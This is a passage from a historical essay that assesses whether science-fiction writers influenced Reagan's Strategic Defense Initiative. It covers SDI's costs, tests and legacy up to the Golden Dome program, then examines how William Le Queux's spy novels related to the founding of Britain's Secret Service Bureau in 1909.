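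Teller described the X-ray laser that Wood's group was developing at Livermore. It consisted of a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal rods, each aimed at a different missile. When the bomb exploded, the rods would turn some of its energy into X-ray beams in the instant before they were destroyed. Teller wanted to launch these weapons from submarines once an attack had begun. Watkins didn't adopt the plan because he considered nuclear weapons in space politically impossible. But he came away from the lunch with Teller's assurance, given in answer to his question, that the laboratories could unquestionably make missile defense feasible within twenty years.

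Watkins then had two officers, Captain Linton Brooks and Admiral W. J. Holland, write a five-minute briefing. It recommended putting a few MX missiles in existing silos and moving over the long term to a strategy based on defense. The other chiefs accepted it on February 5. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disagreed but thought the president should hear it.

Vessey presented the chiefs' view to Reagan on February 11. McFarlane broke in to make sure that Reagan grasped its importance, and Reagan asked each chief in turn whether he agreed. All of them did, and Reagan asked them to work up a proposal. They had told him only that it was time to explore the possibility of a defense, not that one would work. But he had wanted to hear something like this since at least 1979, and the chiefs were his highest-ranking military advisers.

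### Forty days to the speech

McFarlane gave the work to three National Security Council staff members and told them to consult only the chiefs and their staff, though they also had some contact with industry and the national laboratories. He expected to have until at least April. In mid-March Reagan, worried about his military budget and the freeze, asked for something new to announce in a speech that month. McFarlane spent the weekend of March 19 writing the passage on missile defense while others wrote the rest.

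Baucom could not fully reconcile people's memories of the next few days. Keyworth said McFarlane told him about the plan on Saturday, March 19, but McFarlane said it was Tuesday the 22nd. By one account, Vessey and Watkins approved a draft on the 20th aboard a plane about to leave Washington. Weinberger received a draft from McFarlane, probably on the 22nd. Poindexter remembered Richard Burt of the State Department as one of the loudest opponents before the speech, but Burt said he first heard of the plan on the morning of the 23rd, in Canada, and objected only afterward. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, telephoned from Portugal to try to stop it.

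In *A Shield in Space?* (1989), Sanford Lakoff and Herbert York describe the decision as the work of one president, who acted on the advice of "a handful of like-minded political supporters" and consulted neither the State nor the Defense Department. York had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, and both men thought SDI was a dangerous illusion. Baucom's evidence shows that they overstated the Defense Department's exclusion, since the chiefs had recommended a new effort and Weinberger saw the text. But they were right that the idea lacked expert review. Nobody had studied whether the country could build what Reagan was about to ask for, and his science adviser had only days to object.

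Neither the Council nor any of its novelists appears in Baucom's account of the six years before the speech. (Jack London does, as an early member of a San Francisco club to which Hume belonged.)

### What the space enthusiasts did contribute

Westwick (2018), in *From the Club of Rome to Star Wars*, studied the L5 Society and found that its space enthusiasts mingled with weapon designers and military planners in the 1970s. He could have been expected to find any link between the Council and the speech, but he concluded that no evidence from the time shows that the Council had a direct role in the policy. McCray concluded that, at least until firm proof turns up, Heinlein's belief in his own influence is "more grounded in fiction than fact."

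Westwick does credit the enthusiasts with arguing early and in public. In May 1976 Keith Henson, who had founded the L5 Society with his wife Carolyn, wrote in its newsletter that solar power satellites could also run lasers for missile defense. He raised the subject "with considerable reluctance," and some readers objected. By June 1979 he was no longer reluctant, and suggested that the military could pay for the machinery to bring asteroids into Earth orbit, where they would serve as "space forts" armed with lasers and particle beams. In a 1981 article called "Lase the nukes," Carolyn Henson praised lasers as "surgical" and "elegant" and noted the irony of an antiwar protester supporting them.

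Keith Henson's first article appeared before Hunter circulated his paper, but that doesn't mean Hunter or Wallop read it. Westwick considers the article one of the earliest public discussions of lasers in space. Governments were already working on space weapons. Bateman (2023) reports in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* that the Soviet Union resumed testing antisatellite weapons less than a year after the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight in 1975, and that Gerald Ford approved an American antisatellite program in his last 48 hours as president. Bateman sees SDI as in large part a product of this competition.

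Two other contributions are more concrete. Wood, a member of the L5 Society, made the X-ray laser a centerpiece of the public debate over SDI. Graham also hired some of High Frontier's staff from the society, which had mailing lists and people with political campaign experience. The money, the panel and the meeting with Reagan all came from Republican donors and friends of the president, so Pournelle's claim that Graham "took the remains of the L5 Society and built his High Frontier" out of them is only partly true.

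### "Obsolete" and "avenge"

The textual evidence that the Council influenced Reagan's speech is slightly stronger than it first appears. Peter Vajk's 1978 book and the speech both use "render" and "obsolete." Vajk was at the Council's first meeting, according to Michaud, and Gregory Benford, whose 1981 article also used "obsolete," took part in the Council's work. Reagan himself added the "impotent and obsolete" sentence by hand to a draft dated March 22, so no speechwriter could have supplied it without his knowledge.

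But in May 1981 Senator Harrison Schmitt, a former astronaut, was already saying that new technology would "make weapons of mass destruction obsolete," while describing what Reagan understood about lasers. Reagan may have got the word "obsolete" from Schmitt, or Schmitt from Reagan, or both from the many other people talking about lasers. Dates can rule out some directions of borrowing, since Vajk can't have copied a speech that Reagan gave five years later, but they can't distinguish between copying, a common source and coincidence. For example, Heinlein's letter to Oliver credited the speech to a "handful" of people, and Lakoff and York blamed it on "a handful" of Reagan's supporters, though they had almost certainly never seen the letter.

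The phrase "assured survival" presents the same problem. The Council put it in the title of its August 1983 report, and Reagan used it soon after his speech, but Bendetsen had already used it in a letter to the White House in July 1981.

Another line in the speech has a documented source. The briefing that Brooks and Holland wrote for Watkins contained the question "Wouldn't it be better to protect the American people rather than avenge them?" Watkins used it with the chiefs on February 5, and Vessey repeated it to Reagan on February 11. Reagan answered, "Don't lose those words." On the March 22 draft he wrote by hand, "Would it not be better to save lives than to avenge them?" One participant later told a friend that Reagan had come up with the line during the meeting, but it was already in the February 5 briefing. The contrast between protecting and avenging is unusual enough to recognize,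 and several people remembered Reagan hearing it. Nobody has found comparable evidence that the speech borrowed a phrase from the Council.

### The Council on the five tests

| Test | Council's paper, 1981 | High Frontier's memo, January 1982 | Chiefs' briefing, February 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached Reagan | Claimed by the L5 Society, denied by an aide | Yes, by hand | Yes, in person |
| Came before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
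| Offered something new | No | Very little | Yes, the chiefs' unanimous support |
| Left a document showing the link | None found | Reagan's letter, but no program followed | Yes, for the "avenge" line |
| Changed the outcome | Very unlikely | Possibly, by keeping the idea alive | Probably, at least the timing |

The Council clearly passes only the test of timing. On the first test, the best lead is now McFarlane's letter acknowledging the Council's work, because he drafted the crucial passage of the speech. Michaud gives no date for the letter. McFarlane was deputy national security adviser both before the speech and in August 1983, when the Council finished its second report, so he may have been acknowledging something he received after the speech. A letter dated before the speech would show that the Council's work had reached him by then, but not that he learned anything from the paper.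 By 1982 he could have heard the case for missile defense from Graham, Wallop's allies in the Senate or his own staff.

Another possible explanation for the lack of a document is that officials kept the Council out of their papers as well as their interviews. McCray suggests that they were unwilling to admit a debt to science fiction writers. This explanation is reasonable, but three things count against it.

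Reagan praised Pournelle and Ing's book, and he and Keyworth both complimented the Council in writing, so the White House does not seem to have been embarrassed by the association.

Victor Reis, one of two colleagues to whom Keyworth showed the draft speech, gave the firmest denial, telling Michaud that the Council's reports had not reached the president. Reis had little reason to protect SDI, since he opposed missile defense and eventually resigned over it. If he had wanted to discredit the program, he could have said that it came from science fiction writers.

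Third, people did try to hide their advice to Reagan on this subject, and failed. Hume joined Bendetsen's panel on condition that nobody would identify him with it. Bendetsen told everyone involved to avoid publicity, so that the initiative would appear to be Reagan's own. But he kept the agendas, the drafts and the angry letters to Graham, and Baucom read them within a few years. The Council was far less discreet than Bendetsen, so if it had been advising the president, its members would probably have left at least as many records.

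The Council could have influenced the Initiative through conversations that left no record. The most likely path would run from the Council to Wood, from Wood to his mentor Teller, and from Teller to Watkins at lunch. But Wood and Teller had been working on these weapons at Livermore for years, and the laser Teller described to Watkins was their own. If ideas passed between the laboratory and the Council's meetings at Larry Niven's house, they more likely went from the physicists to the novelists.

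## What the Strategic Defense Initiative cost, built and changed

SDI formally began in January 1984, ten months after the speech, by taking over about $1 billion worth of missile defense work already under way at laboratories and contractors. AIP's *SDI*, an article that the American Institute of Physics published in January 1987, compares what the government had planned to spend on missile defense before the speech, what Reagan then requested, and what Congress approved. The figures are in billions of dollars:

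| Budget year | Planned before the speech | Requested for SDI | Approved by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 |

In its first full budget year, SDI received less than the government had planned, before Reagan's speech, to spend on missile defense that year. Over the three years, Congress approved $8.3 billion, compared with $6.4 billion in the earlier plan. So the speech added about $1.9 billion, or more if Congress would have cut the earlier plan too.

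The military's share then leveled off at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The Space Review puts the total at $26 billion over ten years, including the cost of more than a dozen spacecraft. Two former directors of the program, James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, gave a figure of $30 billion in the title of a 1993 report.

### What the experts told Reagan

Reagan first asked experts to assess his idea ten weeks after he announced it, when he appointed three panels. Hafner's *Assessing the President's Vision* (1985) compared the two reports that became public and found that they gave contradictory advice. The contradiction was easy to miss because Caspar Weinberger's own report copied so much of their wording that everyone seemed to agree.

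James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led the panel on technology. The panel started from the fact that a missile is the best target while its engines are burning, because it still carries all its warheads and decoys. Once the attacking missiles released them, the defense might face thousands of warheads and perhaps hundreds of thousands of decoys. The panel therefore thought an effective defense would depend strongly on hitting missiles during this boost phase, which meant putting weapons in space. Further layers of defense would intercept whatever got through.

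If three layers of defense fail independently and each misses one target in ten, one target in a thousand gets past all three. That would be 30 of the 30,000 warheads the panel thought the Soviets might someday have. But Hafner pointed out that layers sharing sensor satellites, a central computer or identical software could all fail together, and then thousands of warheads might arrive, however well each layer had done in tests. The panel offered its 99.9 percent figure only as an illustration, and its classified report reportedly called a defense that good "not technically credible."

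The panel also estimated that the system would need about ten million lines of software that would have to run for ten years without maintenance. It expected the hardest research problems to take ten to twenty years. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, who led the panel's work on directed-energy weapons (beams of light or particles) and became SDI's first chief scientist, recalls a five-year, $25 billion research plan. According to Hafner, the panel had instructions not to embarrass the president, and its public summary ended on "a sense of optimism." Fletcher was more careful when he told the Senate that the panel had concluded "by taking an optimistic view" that a robust defense could eventually work.

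The panel thought weapons in orbit might need shields weighing 100 tons or more, and suggested bringing the material from the Moon or nearby asteroids, though nothing came of this. The idea resembles Keith Henson's "space forts" of 1979, and the similarity is less likely to be a coincidence than the shared use of the word "obsolete." But Gerard O'Neill had been promoting the use of lunar material since the 1970s, when Fletcher was running NASA, so Fletcher could have heard of it without the L5 Society's newsletter.

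A second panel, under the strategist Fred Hoffman, looked at policy. It calculated that four layers of defense, each stopping half the warheads that reached it, would together stop 94 percent. Of 5,000 warheads aimed at cities, about 300 would arrive, enough to destroy much of urban America. The panel recommended building partial defenses sooner, to protect military targets and make a Soviet attack less likely to succeed. These defenses would have strengthened deterrence, though Reagan had said he wanted to escape it.

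In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society reviewed lasers and particle beams in detail and estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. The group thought that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack.

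### What the program tested

SDI's managers tested components of a missile defense but never a complete system. In 1984 an interceptor with an infrared sensor destroyed a dummy warhead in space above the Pacific. In 1985 a laser burned through the casing of a Titan missile on the ground, and another bounced off a mirror on the space shuttle. In September 1986, shortly before budget hearings, one satellite tracked another and crashed into it. AIP reports that the program's successes always became public when Abrahamson or Weinberger was due to appear before an important committee.

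By then the program was very different from the one people had argued about in 1983. Managers had shelved space-based lasers and cut back electromagnetic guns. They now wanted to put the free-electron laser, the program's centerpiece, on mountaintops, where it would be cheaper and easier to defend. They were considering using particle beams to tell warheads from decoys. Edward Teller's X-ray laser, which George Keyworth later called "a pack of lies, unadulterated lies," had also lost favor.

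SDI officials told senators that launching a full system might take 2,000 shuttle flights. NASA hoped to reach 16 a year, so the launches alone would have taken 125 years.

Brilliant Pebbles, the design that eventually won, was a swarm of small interceptors that would ram missiles during boost. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) explains that each interceptor would orbit inside a "life jacket," a satellite with its own sensors. Each could spot a launch by itself, so the system needed no separate warning satellites and no large battle stations for an enemy to shoot at. Lowell Wood, a member of the Council, was one of the design's main promoters. He therefore did help shape the content of SDI, but in his role as a weapons physicist with the backing of a laboratory.

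### The price of one more missile

Paul Nitze, the State Department's senior arms control adviser, set two conditions for any missile defense. It had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost effective at the margins," meaning that the Soviets would have to spend more to overwhelm it than the United States would spend to expand the defense to match.

Some invented prices show why the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a missile with ten warheads costs the Soviets $50 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. A ground-based defense that fires two interceptors at each warhead needs 20 more for every missile the Soviets add. Those interceptors cost $200 million, four times as much as the missile. Basing interceptors in space was attractive because they could hit the missile during boost, before it releases its warheads, when two interceptors costing $20 million would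 be enough.

But satellites keep moving, and most of them would be over an ocean or the wrong continent when the missile took off. If one in 20 is within range, the defense must keep 40 in orbit to fire two. That costs $400 million, eight times what the Soviets spend. For the defense to spend less than the Soviets, each interceptor would have to cost less than $1.25 million.

The Soviets could also make the ratio worse. In December 1986 they presented a book of countermeasures that included space mines, dummy missiles and faster-burning rockets. Fewer interceptors can reach a rocket that burns for less time, so the defense has to put more in orbit. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, said that cost favored the countermeasures "by a wide margin."

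SDI's supporters replied, reasonably, that a defense could be useful without winning this race. A panel of the George C. Marshall Institute, a pro-SDI research group, argued in December 1986 that nobody attacks first without "a very high probability" of success. It claimed that ground-based interceptors could stop more than 90 percent of 10,000 warheads by 1994. Up to 1,000 would still arrive, but the Soviets could not know which ones. This is a sound argument for better deterrence, but not for the protection Reagan had promised.

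### From a shield to a few dozen interceptors

Some of SDI's supporters gave up on the original plan early. In a 1986 letter to Reagan, conservative members of Congress, including Dan Quayle and Jack Kemp, warned that ten more years of studying a futuristic system was "not politically sustainable." They wanted simpler, mostly ground-based defenses by the end of the decade, and Teller agreed.

President George H. W. Bush narrowed the goal in 1991 to stopping a limited or accidental attack, with about 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles as one layer of the defense. The Soviet Union, the enemy that had justified the expense, dissolved that December. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI organization and ended Brilliant Pebbles. By then no one had shown that a space-based shield could meet Nitze's two conditions, and the ABM Treaty prohibited the tests that might have shown whether it could.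 Congress had also never provided as much money as Reagan wanted.

Work on ground-based defenses continued. Internet Scout (2000) summarized a government estimate that a national system would cost up to $60 billion, and called the system the "offspring" of Star Wars. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build a defense against small attacks. By 2025 that defense had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, according to NY1 (2025). SDI had helped keep missile defense a Republican cause, but it ended nine years before the U.S. left the treaty.

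### A rocket and a Moon mission

The Council can claim more credit for the DC-X, a small test rocket, than for SDI. In early 1989 Jerry Pournelle, Daniel Graham and Maxwell Hunter took a proposal to Quayle, who had just become vice president and would chair the National Space Council. Hunter wanted a reusable rocket that would reach orbit without dropping stages, land upright and soon fly again. By Pournelle's account, the group had developed the idea at Larry Niven's house. In 1991 the SDI organization hired McDonnell Douglas to build the DC-X as a one-third-scale test vehicle. On its first flight, in New Mexico in August 1993, it rose about 150 feet, moved sideways and landed upright. NASA later took over the vehicle, which toppled on landing and burned in 1996.

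Here the Council had a specific proposal and met with an official who could act on it, and a vehicle much like the one it proposed flew four years later. But the design came from Hunter, a rocket engineer, and SDI's managers wanted cheap launches anyway because they hoped to put thousands of interceptors in orbit. Michaud had predicted in 1986 that SDI would need cheaper rockets. The Council probably got the project started sooner, but someone might have tried it anyway.

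The Council's 1981 price list also included a probe to an asteroid or over the Moon's poles. In 1994 SDI's successor agency flew a very similar mission, Clementine. It orbited the Moon over its poles and was supposed to continue to an asteroid, but a software error used up its fuel. Dodge notes that Clementine tested nearly all the first-generation hardware of Brilliant Pebbles in space and found signs of water at the lunar poles.

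Clementine's program manager, Stewart Nozette, had written about asteroid mining for the L5 Society's newsletter before working with Wood at Livermore. (He later went to prison for trying to sell satellite secrets.) Nobody has linked Clementine to the Council's paper, and planetary scientists had wanted a lunar polar orbiter for years. But Nozette's career fairly clearly connects the space enthusiasts to an SDI product. Clementine is also a small example of the military paying for space exploration, which Norman Spinrad thought was the Council's intention.

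Dodge counts many other benefits, from surgical implants to infrared sensors that cost a twentieth as much per pixel, and concludes that the country got its money's worth. These claims are hard to check. The Space Review found no detailed history of SDI's effect on infrared sensors, and called some of Livermore's claims for the X-ray laser program "a bit dubious."

### Did it bankrupt the Soviet Union?

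The largest claim made for SDI is that it helped end the Cold War even though it never worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote of the Soviets that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge." Margaret Thatcher was skeptical at first but came to consider SDI the most important decision of Reagan's presidency.

The best evidence for this comes from the October 1986 summit at Reykjavik. Before leaving Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev warned that another stage of the arms race was "beyond our strength" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. At the summit, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan insisted on testing outside it. Gorbachev repeated his demand twenty times on the last afternoon, by an American official's count. "It's laboratory or goodbye," he said, and they left without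 an agreement.

Gorbachev was obviously worried, since he made the demand twenty times. Yonas found that Gorbachev's military advisers had added to his worry by telling him that the Soviets were four or five years behind in space-based defenses. In 1987 the Soviet Union signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 it signed a treaty cutting strategic arms. Critics had wrongly predicted that SDI would make such agreements impossible.

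But SDI could have bankrupted the Soviet Union only by making it spend more, and there is little evidence that it did. Vitaly Shlykov, of Soviet military intelligence, said that "nobody considered a practical response." Sagdeev called the idea that SDI caused the collapse "nonsense," and another of Gorbachev's science advisers, Evgeny Velikhov, called it a historic injustice. These men had little wish to credit Reagan, but the spending that Yonas cites doesn't contradict them. The Energia rocket and the Soviet space shuttle cost 16.5 billion rubles over 18 years, but the program began well before 1983. A Soviet general said that his country had spent "tens of times more" than the Americans, but he was referring to a range of programs, including an X-ray laser test in the 1970s.

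In defending SDI, Dodge argues that it strained the Soviet economy but did not expand the arms race. These claims are hard to reconcile. She quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, on Soviet habits: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If Brown was right, the Soviets would have spent the money anyway. Her claim about the Soviet economy is more plausible if it means that SDI made the Soviets fear future costs, rather than that it made them spend more.

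Yonas explains the fear differently. The Soviets were about to launch Polyus, a test version of an orbiting laser weapon, and he thinks Gorbachev wanted a ban partly to restrain his own arms industry. Polyus failed to reach orbit in 1987 and fell into the Pacific. Yonas admits that his explanation is partly guesswork. He also concluded that the Cold War was ending on its own and that SDI prevented a deal on abolishing nuclear weapons. That overall verdict carries more weight, because he had every reason to be proud of the program.

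Gorbachev's scientists told him the shield wouldn't work, but he might still have feared that SDI could be used for attack. In *The strategic offense initiative?* (2014), Peter Westwick argues that historians have neglected these Soviet fears of "space-strike weapons." The fears had some basis. Hafner explained that any weapon able to hit missiles from orbit could destroy satellites long before it was good enough for defense, so whichever side fired first would gain a great advantage. Russians, like Americans, had been reading about beam weapons for decades. Westwick begins the paper with passages on them from Dostoevsky's diary and from Aleksei Tolstoy's 1927 novel about a death ray.

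In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. Supporters can credit Reagan's firmness, and critics can say that Gorbachev had stopped worrying about SDI. The program probably gave him one more reason to seek arms cuts, although the Soviet economy had much larger problems. For a time, SDI was also the main obstacle to those cuts.

### Golden Dome

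On January 27, 2025, a week into his second term, Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a new missile shield, which he soon renamed Golden Dome. The second sentence of the order, Federal Register's *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), says that Reagan tried to build a defense against nuclear attack through SDI but that the program ended "before its goal could be realized." Golden Dome's connection to SDI is therefore documented, unlike the Council's. The order also guarantees a "secure second-strike capability," meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so Trump did not adopt Reagan's whole vision.

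The order requires interceptors in space that can hit missiles during boost. Lair and colleagues describe Brilliant Pebbles as "more or less the Golden Dome program" of today. They used a model that Teller and a colleague published in 1990 to estimate that such a system would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the order's aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives realistic numbers for applying Nitze's rule. The defense needs 20 interceptors within range to fire two shots at each of ten missiles launched together. It needs 7,800 in orbit to keep 20 in range at all times, or 390 for each one it can use. Each additional missile would therefore require 780 more interceptors, which would cost about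 $17 billion at $22 million each. Interceptors fall out of orbit after about five years, so the 20-year cost is closer to $74 billion per missile. The defense would need fewer interceptors per missile if the attacker spread out the launches, but no country pays anything close to $17 billion for a missile.

Cheap launches would do little to change this. The reusable rockets that Hunter and Pournelle wanted have largely arrived, and commercial rockets have removed part of the problem that SDI's planners faced. CBO assumed that launch prices would fall further, to $500 per kilogram. At that price, launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the interceptors, and the rest is the cost of the satellites.

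General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimates misunderstand his design. He could be right, since CBO estimated the cost of its own reconstruction of the system. But Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused to brief CBO on the actual design. Guetlein's figure may be lower partly because it leaves out most of the space weapons. According to Defense One (2026), CBO's total falls to $448 billion without them, and Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put them into production if they are unaffordable.

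Guetlein has also narrowed the first goal. By 2028 he wants to combine existing defenses against smaller states and against a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Lasers and other new technology would come by 2035. In August 2026 he announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four tests for the space-based interceptors, a ground test that involved passing data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. Flight tests will begin in 2027, and each team that completes the next stage will earn $126 million. The program's deputy director said in November that its command software had also been tested and "passed with flying colors," but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few details are available.

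Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in a single 2025 law, about what SDI spent in ten years, although a dollar bought much more in the 1980s. The administration requested another $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader considers unlikely to pass. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead, and asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

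## Cases with dated official documents: British spy novels in 1909 and the film "WarGames" in 1983

The Council barely appears in official papers from before Reagan's speech. Two other claims about fiction's influence on defense policy are much better documented. The first is that William Le Queux, a British thriller writer, helped create the agency now called MI5, which catches foreign spies in Britain. The second is that the film "WarGames" led to the first American directive on computer security, which Reagan signed in 1984. Both claims are partly true, but in each case officials had wanted much of the resulting policy before the story appeared.

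### "The Invasion of 1910"

Le Queux wrote about five novels a year and earned 12 guineas per thousand words, the same rate as H. G. Wells. He liked to present himself as a spymaster. *In the Service of Empire*, by Moran and Johnson, describes how he made his name in 1894 with a story about a French invasion of England, then made the Germans his villains as public opinion shifted.

The *Daily Mail* began serializing "The Invasion of 1910" in March 1906. Le Queux worked on it with Lord Roberts, a former commander of the British forces who was campaigning for compulsory military training. According to Morrison's *Staging the state of exception* (2025), the two men toured southern and eastern England for four months at the newspaper's expense to work out where a German army would march. The paper's owner, Alfred Harmsworth, rejected their route because it missed the towns where people bought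 his paper. When the serial began, men in German uniforms paraded through London to advertise it, and the paper's circulation rose by 80,000. In the story, about a hundred German spies already living in London wreck railways and cut telephone lines to help the invaders. Moran and Johnson report that the book sold over a million copies in 27 languages, while Morrison counts 27 editions, so a figure has probably been misreported.

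The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, called Le Queux a "pernicious scaremonger" in Parliament. In 1905 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned the country's defenses, had concluded that no enemy could land a force big enough to threaten Britain's independence. The government reopened the question under pressure from the public, the *Mail* and other newspapers. A subcommittee met 16 times between November 1907 and July 1908, heard Roberts on its first day, and again found a surprise invasion impossible. The serial had an agenda effect, since it helped get the question reopened, but it did not change the official conclusion.

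Erskine Childers's earlier novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) had worked in much the same way. In it, two yachtsmen discover a German plan to invade England from the Frisian coast. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, asked naval intelligence whether the plan would work. Its director sent experts to look at the coast, then judged the book excellent as a novel but "rubbish" as a war plan. Childers implied in a postscript that he had pushed the government into creating a defense committee and strengthening the navy, but Morrison notes that both were already under way. His practical contribution came in 1906, when the Admiralty wanted information about the same coast and he gave it his own charts.

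### The War Office's earlier hunt for spies

Le Queux did not introduce the War Office to the idea of German spies. In 1903 it hired William Melville, the former head of Scotland Yard's Special Branch, for secret investigations, and from 1905 he concentrated increasingly on suspicious Germans. In 1906 he decided that some Germans in Epping, outside London, were learning the roads to guide an invading army. The local police superintendent laughed at him, and Andrew (2009), in *Defend the Realm*, the authorized history of MI5, agrees with the superintendent. Melville also proposed that the police, the post office and the coast guard watch suspected foreigners throughout the country, but the Home Office did not respond.

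In April 1907 a conference of army and navy officials also recommended stricter laws against espionage and an investigation into police surveillance of foreigners. *The Failure of British Counter-Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* (Hiley, 1985) dates the effective beginning of modern British counterespionage to that conference. Its proposals were what remained of a much larger emergency powers bill that War Office intelligence had been advocating since an invasion scare in 1888, before Le Queux had published any invasion stories.

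James Edmonds took over the War Office's counterespionage section late in 1907. He found papers on the Boer War and a few scraps about France and Russia, but "nothing whatever about Germany." He had a staff of two and £200 a year, according to *Early secret agents* (Knightley, 1993). Edmonds sincerely believed the German spies were real, and he also wanted a bigger budget. He learned how spies worked partly from a memoir by a former French agent. By about January 1909, his section had mapped 103 suspicious incidents.

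### Seventy-six suspicious cases

Le Queux returned to the subject in 1909 with *Spies of the Kaiser*, which claimed that Germany had more than 5,000 agents in Britain. On February 27, the *Weekly News*, a penny paper that was about to serialize the novel, offered readers £10 for accounts of their own encounters with foreign spies. The first episode appeared on March 13. On March 25, the government issued terms of reference for a subcommittee on foreign espionage. The subcommittee, chaired by the war secretary, Richard Haldane, first met on March 30.

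Edmonds was the main witness on intelligence. He admitted that neither the police nor the post office had ever reported a case of spying to the War Office, and that he had no direct evidence of German plans to blow anything up. The subcommittee asked him to list the known cases before its second meeting. He listed 76: five from 1907, 47 from 1908 and 24 from the first three months of 1909.

Le Queux supplied five of the 24 cases, and the list identified him only as a well-known writer. In one, he reported that he had nearly run over a cyclist in a lane near Portsmouth. The man was looking at a map and making notes, and he swore in German. Another concerned a Portsmouth hairdresser named Schweiger who took an interest in navy gossip. A third concerned a retired captain, Max Piper, who was accused of acting as a go-between for German agents.

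Le Queux's own reports therefore made up about one case in fifteen. He also forwarded letters from frightened readers, and Morrison, citing Edmonds's later writing, considers this material essential to the list. But replies to the *Weekly News* could account for at most 19 more cases, because the paper made its offer only at the end of February. The other 52 cases date from 1907 and 1908. The list seems to date cases by when they were reported, since Le Queux had met his cyclist the summer before. Knightley writes that Le Queux gave Edmonds a list of fictional cases prepared for the novel, and that the subcommittee's mood changed when Edmonds presented this evidence, but judging by these numbers, Le Queux seems to have played a smaller part.

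Le Queux may have influenced the earlier cases less directly. "The Invasion of 1910" had been out for a year or more when people reported them, and it may have taught some of those people to suspect any German with a map, though no document could settle whether it did. The serial cannot explain the suspicion of at least one man, Franz Losel, a photographer at Sheerness. Scotland Yard had investigated him in 1904, and he had appeared in court for spying in 1905, before the serial appeared.

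Historians can be this precise because the subcommittee's file, the Committee of Imperial Defence's *Foreign Espionage in the United Kingdom* (1909), survives in the National Archives at Kew. The file is much less useful for explaining why Haldane changed his mind. In July 1908 he had told the House of Commons there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German spy network. When the War Office obtained a letter in which a German officer begged his girlfriend in Bournemouth to flee before the coming invasion, Haldane suggested it might have more to do with the "white-slave traffic," meaning forced prostitution. According to Hiley, he had apparently also seen Le Queux's reports and returned them without comment.

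Yet at the first meeting Haldane said it was "quite clear" that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance in Britain. Edmonds did not finish his list until two weeks later, so it cannot have persuaded Haldane. Edmonds attributed Haldane's change of mind to a report from the mayor of Canterbury, whose credibility the police doubted. Hiley could not establish when Haldane changed his mind, but notes that on March 17 Haldane had attended an army exercise at Hastings in which imaginary German spies blew up railway bridges and tunnels.

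Morrison thinks Haldane's reasons were political, and Haldane's letter to Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister, supports this. Haldane wrote that the stories reaching the War Office were "almost always ridiculous" but revealed "a dangerous state of nervousness" about sending troops overseas. He had spent years creating an expeditionary force to fight abroad, and a frightened public might insist on keeping it at home. If Morrison is right, Le Queux influenced Haldane mainly by scaring voters, and his accounts of the cyclist and the hairdresser had little effect.

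### A bureau with three jobs

At the second meeting, on April 20, General Spencer Ewart, the director of military operations, asked whether the government could set up a small secret service bureau. A working group under Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, delivered its report eight days later, in a single copy to keep it secret. According to Jeffery's authorized history, *MI6*, the group proposed three jobs for the bureau. It would stand between the government and foreigners who had secrets to sell. It would send agents around Britain and work with the police to find out how much foreign spying was happening there. It would also communicate with an agent based abroad, probably in Brussels, who would collect reports from Britain's other spies.

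Only the second job concerned the spies in Le Queux's novels. The army and navy wanted the others because they had poor information about German ports and dockyards and were dealing directly with people who sold secrets, which could embarrass the government. Jeffery suspects that Hardinge was responsible for the emphasis on foreign intelligence, since the Foreign Office controlled the money for secret work.

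The Home Office and the post office both advised moderation before the last meeting, on July 12. At that meeting Haldane doubted some supposed German plans that Ewart believed in, and thought the French might have concocted them. The final report nevertheless said that the evidence "left no doubt" about "an extensive system of German espionage." The Secret Service Bureau opened in October with two officers and a budget of just over £2,000 a year. Mansfield Cumming, who later became the first head of MI6, wrote in his diary that on his first full day at the office he "saw no one, nor was there anything to do there." The other officer, Vernon Kell, ran what became MI5.

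Edmonds also gave the subcommittee a complete draft of a new Official Secrets Act. Parliament passed a new act in 1911 without debate. It allowed courts to infer a hostile purpose from a suspect's conduct or "known character," without proof of any particular hostile act. It also extended the list of protected places beyond military sites to include railways, gasworks and waterworks. Morrison sees the influence of Le Queux's fictional saboteurs in this list. That is possible, but army planners had just rehearsed the destruction of railway bridges at Hastings, so they already knew that railways mattered.

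### How many German spies there were

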